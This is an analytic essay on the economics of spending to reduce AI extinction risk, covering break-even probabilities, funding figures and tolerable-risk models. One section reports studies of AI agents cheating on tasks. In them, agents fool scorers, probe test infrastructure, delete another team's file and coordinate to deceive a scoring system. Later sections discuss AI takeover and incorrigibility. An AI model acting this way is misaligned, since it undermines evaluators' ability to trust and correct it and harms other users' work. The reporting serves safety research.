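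Comparing the cost and benefit in dollars shows the error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. In the model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. By Jones's shortcut, a person would pay at most $100,000 to remove the entire 1% risk, which is still less than the $134,000 cost.

A smaller budget would still cost more than it is worth. In slides from August 2025, Jones states the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person and costs $85,000. The first dollars are more effective than the average, but each still lowers the risk by only about 1 in 25 million, while Lashkari's version of the condition requires 1 in 10 million per dollar.

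With consistent units, the break-even probability at Jones's baseline is about 2.4%, so at a 1% risk the optimal spending is zero. Optimal spending rises to 1% of GDP a year at a risk of about 2.6%, 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk, and 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk. The slides end by proposing a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. Even this amount needs a risk of about 2.4%, because the return on the first dollars determines whether any spending is worthwhile.

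The simple test from earlier gives nearly the same answer. The $850 billion programme costs about 3% of one year's GDP and, with Jones's φ and ξ, would remove about 1% of the baseline risk. Under that test, it breaks even at a 2.5% probability of catastrophe.

One way to keep the published thresholds is to assume that safety spending works far better than Jones says. If spending a year's GDP removed 99.9% of the reducible risk instead of 50%, the break-even probability would be the published 0.24%. That assumption is close to the one in the running example, where $850 billion removes a tenth of the whole risk.

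The table gives the break-even probability for other inputs, changing one at a time unless noted. The optimal shares and the first column of thresholds follow Jones's calibration. In the last column, costs and benefits are in the same units.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP at a 1% risk, Jones's units | Break-even probability, Jones's units | Break-even probability, consistent units |
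|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Reducible share (φ) 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| Reducible share (φ) 0.8 | 20.8% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Effectiveness (ξ) 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| Effectiveness (ξ) 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| φ and ξ both 0.2 | 0% | 1.8% | 18% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.39% | 1.9% |
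| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.20% | 3.9% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

A lower break-even probability can come with a smaller optimal budget. Raising the effectiveness of spending from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the break-even probability by more than half, but it also lowers the optimal share from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less spending is needed to reduce the risk by the same amount.

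The choice of units reverses how the timing of the danger affects the threshold. In Jones's version, a longer period lowers the threshold because there are more years in which to spend. With consistent units, a longer period raises it, because the extra years of spending also cost money and the people saved have fewer years left to live.

In the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each of its members at twice the remaining life of an average American. He says this is equivalent to tripling the value of life, but the 29.5% he reports corresponds to multiplying it by about 3.7. That factor would result if he shortened the lives of people now alive by ten years but not those of the newborn. Exact tripling would give about 27%, and a threshold of 0.08% instead of 0.06%.

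Most of the thresholds in the last column are between 1% and 8%. A lower bound of 0.5% would be above the published baseline threshold but below all of these, even the one that counts a future generation.

Chevalier's main criticism is of how Jones values life, and it would raise the thresholds further. She calls Jones's core message "incontrovertible" but questions whether people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. As a check, she estimates how much the United States has spent per life saved by defending itself against asteroids. She puts the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys all or much of the country at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that recent work, including a spacecraft that changed an asteroid's path in 2022, has halved it. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. The work cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per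 life, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a death ten years away.

If the country valued protection from AI at this rate, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher, and the baseline threshold would be 24% in consistent units. This would be a strange basis for policy, though, because what a government has spent on a danger is weak evidence of what its citizens would pay if they understood it. Chevalier's alternative explanation for the low spending is that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge and puts little pressure on politicians. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% thought the agency should not do it.

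Counting losses other than deaths would lower the thresholds. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. Jones's model leaves these out, so safety spending that also made them less likely would be worth more than the formula implies.

### Ten million simulations

Jones ran the model 10 million times with random inputs and calculated the best level of spending each time, so his conclusion does not depend on the baseline case. He drew each input from a range in which every value was equally likely: 0% to 2% for the baseline risk, 0 to 1 for the reducible share, 0 to 0.99 for the effectiveness, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the length of the period.

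| | Baseline ranges | One future generation counts | Risk from 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the optimal shares | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified "in most cases" comes from the 65.1% figure. Fewer than 2% of baseline runs give spending between zero and 1% of GDP, which fits the steep rise in spending just above the threshold.

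These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. He calls the range for the risk relatively conservative, but he picked it to show what happens under different assumptions, and no evidence makes 0.1% exactly as likely as 1.9%. Extending that range to 10% cuts the share of runs with zero spending from a third to an eighth. If costs and benefits were counted in consistent units, roughly 85% of runs from the baseline ranges would give zero spending, as would about half of those from the wider range.

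The mean of 8.1% is also not necessarily the right amount to spend when the inputs are uncertain, because the person in each run knows both the risk and the effectiveness before choosing. They spend nothing when the risk is 0.05% and a great deal when it is 1.9%. A real government has to choose one budget before it learns the true risk and effectiveness. It should pick the budget with the highest expected value across all the possibilities, which generally differs from the average of the budgets that would be best in each.

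The difference is easiest to see when only the baseline risk and the reducible share are uncertain. The risk function can be rewritten as:

δ(x) = δ0 − φδ0 × (1 − exp(−αNx))

Only the second term depends on spending, and in it the uncertain quantities φ and δ0 are multiplied together. Its average over all the possibilities therefore depends on their distributions only through the mean of φ × δ0. If φ and δ0 are independent, that mean is the product of their means, 0.5 × 1%, as in the baseline, so the best budget is again 15.8% of GDP in Jones's units. Calculating the best share separately for each possibility and then averaging the shares gives only about 12%.

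Uncertainty about effectiveness or timing does not cancel out as neatly, because both are inside the exponential. If all five inputs vary independently over Jones's baseline ranges, the single best budget is about 11% of GDP in his units, more than the 8.1% he reports, but zero in consistent units.

So a person who maximises expected value needs only the mean of the probabilities they think possible, weighted by their confidence in each, and does not have to decide which one is true. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the risk is 10%, and otherwise that it is zero, has a mean probability of 2.5%. That is just above the consistent break-even point, even though this person thinks there is probably no danger.

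A lower bound on the mean risk therefore does not require ruling out every low value, since the mean can be above the threshold even if many of the possible values are below it. Someone can defend a mean of at least 2.4% by showing that a 10% risk deserves a weight of at least 24%, or that a 50% risk deserves a weight of about 5%. Sceptics can respond by arguing that the high estimates deserve less weight, without having to prove that there is no danger.

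Multiplying the average risk by the average reducible share gives the wrong answer if the two are related. They plausibly are, because if advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control, the risk is high and spending may do little to reduce it. Suppose that two cases are equally likely. In one, the risk is 1.9% and spending can remove only a tenth of it. In the other, the risk is 0.1% and spending can remove nine-tenths. The average risk is still 1% and the average reducible share is still 0.5, as in Jones's baseline, but the mean of their product falls from 0.5% to 0.14%. Even in his units, this cuts the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to about 2%.

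## What safety spending achieves, and why a floor on the risk is not enough

Money spent on AI safety brings a benefit only if it lowers the risk. The fraction removed, r in the basic test, is the reducible share, φ, multiplied by the fraction of the reducible risk that the particular measure removes, written here as e. The test becomes:

p × φ × e × L ≥ C

The $850 billion programme is worth its cost if p × φ × e is at least 0.025 percentage points, where p is the risk, φ is the share of it that can be reduced, and e is the fraction of that share the programme removes. A lower bound on p alone can't establish this. Suppose the risk is known to be at least 20%, but only 5% of it is reducible and the programme removes 1% of the reducible part. If the risk is exactly 20%, it falls by 0.01 points, and the programme returns 40 cents on the dollar. If the risk is only 1%, but 50% of it is reducible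 and the programme removes 20% of the reducible part, the risk falls by 0.1 points and the programme returns four dollars for each dollar spent.

Lower bounds on all three factors would be enough, because multiplying them gives a lower bound on the product, even if the factors are related. If p is at least 1%, φ at least 10% and e at least 1%, the risk falls by at least 0.001 percentage points, which is worth $34 billion. But e is harder to bound than p, because it can be negative if a safety programme makes things worse.

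### Estimates of risk reduction per dollar

In his conclusion, Jones gives his baseline assumption, that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible risk, as an example of spending that is "not that effective". Nobody has spent close to that much on AI safety, so it is hard to tell whether one half is pessimistic. His simulations give equal weight to every value of φ and ξ, which makes their product smaller than 0.01 in only about 6% of runs. This seemingly neutral choice therefore gives little weight to the view that money can achieve almost nothing.

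A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) wrote that its summary of Jones's result seemed to leave out "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". Jones's model includes that term, but he had to assume its value.

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, tried to estimate it. The work is several years older than its publication date. It measures cost per basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point of risk, and it treats the whole AI safety community as one project. The inputs are:

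- the community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%;
- it has between 300 and 10,000 members;
- each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year and has worked for three to seven years.

Dividing the cost by the reduction gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

At $10 million per life, lowering the risk to the US population by one basis point is worth $340 billion, so even the top of that range would be a bargain. Jones's assumptions are far less favourable. With a baseline risk of 1%, the first dollars spent in his model reduce risk at a cost of about $850 billion per basis point, so they don't pay for themselves once costs and benefits are in the same units. The two cost estimates differ by a factor of about 30,000, and neither comes from data.

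The average cost in NunoSempere's model is $94 billion per basis point, much higher than the median, because in a few simulated cases the community achieved almost nothing for its money. Someone with a fixed budget should instead average the risk reduction per dollar, which gives about $7 million per basis point. Both figures are below $340 billion. But the result depends on the lowest reduction the model allows, 0.01%, and the only reason NunoSempere gives for choosing it is that it is "not completely insignificant". The model also ignores the possibility that the community has done harm, which NunoSempere takes seriously elsewhere in the piece.

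Other estimates also rest on judgement. NunoSempere cites a forum user, Linch, who would pay $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Shulman and Thornley's reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement too. A randomized trial of different safety budgets is impossible because there is only one world to test them on. NunoSempere suggests studying intermediate results instead, for example by comparing people who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. Such a study could show whether a fellowship produces more safety researchers, but not how much those researchers reduce the risk.

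### Who pays for AI safety now

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a list from mid-2026, is the best recent count of philanthropic money. Its entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | For 2025, public grants from two of its funds |
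| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | For 2026, twice the growth in its published total from January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess from $130 million in grants so far and its plans for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own announcements |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | For 2026, the middle of its planned range |
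| Six smaller funders | Under $30 million | About $60 million | Announcements and estimates |

The total counts some money twice, because some of these funders give to others on the list. It also leaves out private grants by Coefficient Giving. The total depends partly on what is classified as AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of 89 organisations to one or two causes based on its website, and arrives at $34 million for AI, or 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants.

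Spending has nevertheless grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017, which would make the 2026 figure 200 times as large, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending.

The table excludes spending by governments and AI companies. Public grants can be small. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year as part of a coalition led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Company spending probably matters more. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic used rough labels from a single week in 2026 to estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. The company spent $5.56 billion in total on computing and infrastructure in the second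 quarter. Even if all of that had been for research, 6% would be about $330 million a quarter, or $1.3 billion a year. One company's safety computing could therefore cost nearly as much as all the philanthropy in the table, or much less, not counting salaries.

The $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of US GDP, or roughly $5 per American. The spending breaks even if it lowers the country's risk by 1 in 1.9 million. If the baseline risk is 1%, it has to remove one part in 19,000 of that risk. If the baseline is 0.01%, it has to remove one part in 190. At this level of spending, doubts about the probability of catastrophe matter much less than whether the money reduces the risk at all.

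### Measurements of how AI systems behave

There is good evidence that care changes how AI systems behave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company ran each model through 25 scenarios, five times per variant. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

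OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The uncertainty is large, with an interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences this wide suggest that developers can reduce cheating. But it's unclear how much of the difference comes from safety work, because the models also differ in age, size and training, and Gray Swan doesn't compare the scores with what each company spent.

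In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks and changed only the instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time without a warning, and 8.5% of the time when the instructions listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Adding a few sentences removed about three-quarters of the cheating at almost no cost. But the warning increased cheating in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

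Estimating extinction risk from a cheating rate requires knowing how often cheating leads to a loss of control, and how often a loss of control kills everyone. Nobody has measured either, so we can't conclude that safety spending could remove three-quarters of the extinction risk. The risk also depends on the number of attempts. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 cheats, and even if nearly all were harmless, one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

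Test results may also not carry over to other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low score for an agent working alone is therefore weak evidence of how thousands of them would behave together. Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another during a security test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the scoring system.

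Cheating tests are still relevant to catastrophic risk. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. So the tests are evidence against the view that nothing can be done (e = 0), at least for behaviour that might lead to worse, but they don't give a value for e.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give reasons to expect that success in correcting current models may not carry over to AI that could cause a catastrophe. Developers now correct models by having people rate their answers and training on the ratings. Growiec and Prettner write that this method will not work for AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. They add that people will not be able to rely on trial and error, since an AI that has taken control can stop them from correcting it. If they are right,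 a method could work in every test that people are able to run and still fail on an AI capable of taking control.

### How spending could fail or backfire

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model a better product, and the profits can pay for the next one. NunoSempere raises a broader worry, that people concerned about AI risk drew attention to how powerful the technology could be. The rationalist community, where much of the early concern about AI arose, was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

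NunoSempere offers several replies to the concern that safety work could do harm. Funders can favour work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They can also accept some chance of doing harm if the expected effect is good. Finally, since everyone now knows that AI is powerful, further safety work can hardly reveal this. The last reply addresses the worry about drawing attention to AI, but not the worry about techniques that directly speed up its development.

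In Gan's model, spending can raise the risk even without such side effects. Part of the risk builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, and part comes with each step to a higher level. Suppose a company moves computing power from developing stronger models to safety research, and the research produces nothing useful. Progress slows, the company spends longer at each dangerous level, and the total risk rises. If the research is productive, slower progress also gives it more time to reduce the risk, which can outweigh the longer exposure.

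Testing can also give false reassurance. A company might release a model more widely because it scored well, or a government might relax its rules. The scores can be too favourable. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute treats its measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. Without tests, though, companies would release their models knowing even less. Whether testing does harm depends on how much extra risk people take because of a good result.

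Safety spending may also fail to reach the most dangerous developers. Suppose five companies each create a fifth of the risk, and the $850 billion programme cuts the risk from the two that take part by a tenth. The total risk then falls by only 4%, and the programme's break-even probability rises from 0.25% to about 0.63%. If the careful companies also slow down and the others overtake them, the programme achieves even less.

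One reply is that safety doesn't have to slow a company down. In Gan's baseline, a company takes the extra computing power for safety from its paying customers rather than from its research, so every new capability arrives on schedule. Customers lose about 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. But the model has only one developer, and it has no prices, so it can't show how losing those customers would affect a company's income. Another reply is that careless companies can adopt published safety methods at little cost, although nothing obliges them to.

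Spending can be worthwhile even if it might increase the risk, because expected value depends on the average effect. Suppose the $850 billion programme has a 40% chance of removing a tenth of the risk, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of raising the risk by a tenth. On average it removes 2% of the risk, and it breaks even at a baseline risk of 1.25%. If help and harm were equally likely, the average would be zero and no probability of catastrophe would justify the cost. If harm were more likely, proof of a higher baseline risk would strengthen the case against the programme.

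### The first dollars

Supporters of more spending can reply that the first dollars are likely to be the most productive, because researchers try the most promising and cheapest ideas first. Jones's model includes diminishing returns, but only weak ones at low levels of spending. If g is spending measured in years of GDP, the fraction of the reducible risk removed in his baseline is:

1 − exp(−0.693 × g)

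Replacing g with its square root gives returns that diminish much faster:

1 − exp(−0.693 × √g)

In both versions, spending one year's GDP removes half of the reducible risk, but small budgets have different effects. The first $29 billion, or 0.1% of GDP, removes 0.07% of the reducible risk in Jones's version and 2.2% in the square-root version. If half of the risk is reducible and lives are valued at $10 million each, that $29 billion breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 2.5% in Jones's version and 0.08% in the square-root version. The country may already have spent much of this early money, but that changes the break-even probability little. In the square-root version, if the country has already spent $2.9 billion, the next $29 billion breaks even at about 0.11%.

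The shape of the curve can therefore change the threshold by a factor of 30 even if φ and ξ stay the same, and nobody has measured that shape. Gan also uses a square root for the half of safety learning that depends on dedicated computing power, but this is an assumption.

Returns to safety spending could also start low and rise. Growiec and Prettner argue that there are many ways to give an AI the wrong goals and only one way to get them right. If a half-finished solution protects nobody, early spending achieves little until the solution is finished. This seems more plausible for an AI that takes control than for misuse, where each added safeguard can stop some attackers.

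### When a high risk is hard to reduce

Someone who thinks the risk is high because AI will be hard to control also has a reason to expect less from safety spending. For example, one person might put the risk at 1% and think safety spending could remove half of it, while another puts the risk at 20% but thinks spending could remove only a twentieth of it.

| | Risk of 1% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
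| Reducible share | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Risk that money could remove | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Value of removing all of it | $17 trillion | $34 trillion |
| Return per dollar if the $850 billion programme removes a fifth of it | $4 | $8 |
| Return per dollar if the programme removes a hundredth of it | $0.20 | $0.40 |

Their estimates of the probability differ by a factor of twenty, but their estimates of the benefit differ by only a factor of two. Both should approve the programme if it removes a fifth of the reducible risk and reject it if it removes a hundredth. They would learn more from arguing about what the programme can do than from arguing about whose probability is right.

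A higher estimate of the risk can also mean that spending achieves more, depending on why the estimate is high. Someone might put the risk at 20% because companies are neglecting cheap precautions, and think that spending could halve it. Spending could then remove 10 percentage points of risk, twenty times as much as for the person who starts from 1%.

Gan's results fall between these cases. The same safety budget cuts a 75% risk to 51%, a 25% risk to 14%, a 10% risk to 5.3% and a 5% risk to 2.6%. The highest starting risk is fifteen times the lowest, but the reduction is only about ten times as large (24 percentage points compared with 2.4). Each time, the budget removes just under half of the cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. When the hazard is high, halving it lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than half, because a catastrophe avoided in one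 month may still happen in another.

The effect is this regular because of how Gan set up the model. Gan bases the productivity of safety research on a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a stricter safety regime would lower a 75% risk to 40%. For a starting risk of 25%, Gan reduces the hazard by the same proportion. Under that assumption, a lower bound on the probability gives a lower bound on the benefit. The link is weaker under less favourable assumptions. In the baseline, a constant safety share at the same cost to customers lowers the risk to about 58%. In a scenario where safety research is less productive, carries over poorly to stronger models and speeds up their development, a similar policy leaves the risk at 98%.

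## Models that weigh faster growth against extinction

Jones's spending model assumes that AI arrives on schedule, so safety costs only money. In other economic models, people can avoid the danger by doing without advanced AI, but they then give up the growth it would bring. These models mainly calculate a tolerable risk, which is the highest chance of extinction at which building advanced AI still gives a better expected future than not building it.

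### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. An earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), contains the two models and the numbers described here.

In the simpler model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Survivors keep their higher consumption forever. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing the future is therefore as bad as a 6% cut in consumption, so the 10% gain from another year of AI outweighs the risk.

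This changes as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk-aversion parameter, θ, is 1, it reaches that point only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If θ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If θ is 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

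Jones also tries a risk of 2% a year, and calls both values "completely made up". At 2%, the risk from the first year of AI is as bad as a 12% cut in consumption, while AI adds only 10%, so society should never start, whatever θ is. The loss and gain are equal at a risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. As in Jones's spending model, θ affects only how far to go, not whether to start. Anyone who could defend a lower bound of 1.7% a year could therefore reject the technology without choosing a value for θ.

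The threshold depends on how rich people are. If θ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year. Jones notes that people in poor countries would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for a higher standard of living. This disagreement doesn't appear in a model with one typical person.

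Opposition to AI development can also come from disagreement about who gets the money. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), ordinary households cannot buy shares in the AI companies that stand to gain most. They may prefer to veto AI development even when the winners gain enough to compensate everyone else. They would not veto such development if they could buy the shares. They fear losing out in a world that survives, so a low extinction risk would not reassure them.

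### A single gamble

In Jones's second model, AI brings a one-off risk of extinction at the moment society adopts it. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The tolerable risk is then:

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI)

If AI would make the future 5% more valuable, for example, the tolerable risk is 1 − (1 ÷ 1.05), or 4.8%. The table gives Jones's results, including an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

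| θ | Growth of 10% | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If θ is above 1, the utility from consumption has a maximum. Most Americans are already fairly close to it in this model, so even infinite consumption would add little. If θ is 1 or less, utility has no maximum, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists mostly use values above 1.

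### Why longer lives raise the tolerable risk

AI that speeds up growth might also cure diseases. In the third column of the table, it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If θ is 2, the tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Most of this increase comes from longer lives rather than higher consumption. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and deaths remove another 1%. A constant benefit that shrinks by 2% a year is worth 50 times its yearly value (1 ÷ 0.02). If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the benefit shrinks by 1.5% a year and is worth 67 times its yearly value. A 25% risk of extinction would bring the 67 back down to 50, so longer lives justify a risk of about 25% even if AI adds nothing to growth.

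Jones writes that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. A year of life gained offsets a year of life lost, whereas extra consumption loses value as people get richer. θ therefore matters much less. With the lower death rate, raising θ from 2 to 3 reduces the tolerable risk only from 29% to 26.5%.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk of extinction. In the infinite-consumption case with θ at 2, Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. If AI does not extend lives, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI does extend lives, it rises from 30% to 91%, because the lower rate adds even more to the value of the future that AI could bring.

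These large numbers partly reflect a choice about how to count people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a larger population, and his model treats the additional people as a benefit. In his example, the number of births stays the same each year and lifespans double, so the population also doubles. A utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that outcome. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones says many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the tolerable risk.

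*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), reaches a similar conclusion while counting only people who are already alive. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without a large advance in medicine. In its simplest models, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, successful AI gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. For someone with 40 years left, developing superintelligence would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of dying from it is below 97%.

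That calculation values the 1,300th year of life as much as the coming year, and gives no weight to anyone born later. Bostrom's fuller models include discounting and diminishing returns to extra years, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A lower bound of 10% or 20% would not persuade someone with these values to reject AI. They would need to doubt that AI would extend their life by so much, or think they could get the same benefit later at lower risk.

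### Four steps to extinction

Growiec and Prettner divide the probability of extinction into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p1. It then takes over the main decisions in society with probability p2. Its goals conflict with human survival from the start with probability p3. If they don't, p4 is the probability that the AI is not corrigible, which means that it will not correct its goals when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. In that case extinction comes later. The total is:

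p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first path to extinction has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner choose several sets of values that roughly reproduce well-known people's published estimates. These values are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations, since nobody has asked those people about each step. The last column of the table follows from p3 and p4.

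| Whose estimate the values approximate | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Overall risk | Risk if AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 65% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 19% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% |

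The first three rows have similar overall risks, but the risk after a takeover ranges from 19% to 75%. The welfare comparison starts at the takeover, so using its results requires a probability that AI will cause extinction if it takes over. A bound on the overall risk doesn't provide that probability without a view about p1 and p2.

Growiec and Prettner assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever and AI poses no risk of extinction. If an AI with good, correctable goals takes over, growth might reach 30% a year. If the AI that takes over has the wrong goals from the start, everyone dies at once and utility falls to zero.

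An imaginary planner who wants the best outcome for humanity compares the two options by adding up discounted utility over all future years. Let W0 be the total without a takeover and WA the total with a friendly AI. Setting aside later failures, the expected value of a takeover is (1 − p3) × WA. The tolerable risk is the p3 at which this equals W0, which is 1 − W0 ÷ WA. This is the same formula as Jones's.

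### From 45% to 0.001%

With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% after a takeover, the tolerable risk is 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. (One sentence in the text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but the results table and the later discussion support 0.28%.) If θ is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

The first reason for this spread is that utility has a maximum only when θ is above 1. Growiec and Prettner use this function, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive:

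u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

If θ is 1.5, utility can never exceed 2. The results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the minimum, which gives a utility of 1.99. An AI that made people vastly richer could therefore raise their utility by less than 1%, and no planner would risk much for that. If θ is 1, utility equals the logarithm of consumption and keeps rising. If θ is 0.7 and consumption grows by 30% a year, utility eventually grows by 9% a year. This is faster than the 3% discount rate, so total discounted utility is infinite, and any chance of getting it beats a certain but finite benefit.

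The second reason, which has a larger effect, is that the minimum is so low that small changes in θ greatly change the value of life. The minimum is one 47,000th of today's consumption, or about $1 a year if people now consume about $47,000, and nobody could live on that. The implied value of a year of life is 11 years of consumption if θ is 1, 430 years if θ is 1.5, and 47,000 years if θ is 2. That last value is more than $2 billion, about 9,000 times the value Jones uses.

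Jones avoids this by adjusting his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, whatever θ is. The last column of the table applies this value of life to Growiec and Prettner's case, with the same growth and discount rates.

| θ | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner's model | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
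|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 3 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

With a consistent value of life, raising θ from 1 to 2 lowers the tolerable risk by a factor of about seven, compared with nearly 40,000 in the original calculation. Capping utility makes the planner more cautious, but most of the extreme caution comes from valuing a year of life at hundreds or thousands of years of consumption. Jones's value is much closer to what people pay for safety, so for someone who accepts the other assumptions and a θ of 1.5, 16% is a better guide to the tolerable risk than 0.28%.

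The timing of extinction also matters. With the same discount and growth rates, a planner with a θ of 1.5 would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone if it did so at least 196 years after the takeover. The minimum delay is 42 years with a θ of 1 and about 20 years with a θ of 0.7. These results follow from a 3% discount rate, at which a benefit 196 years away counts for less than 0.3% of the same benefit today. Someone who thinks later generations matter as much as the present one would reject the AI in all three cases.

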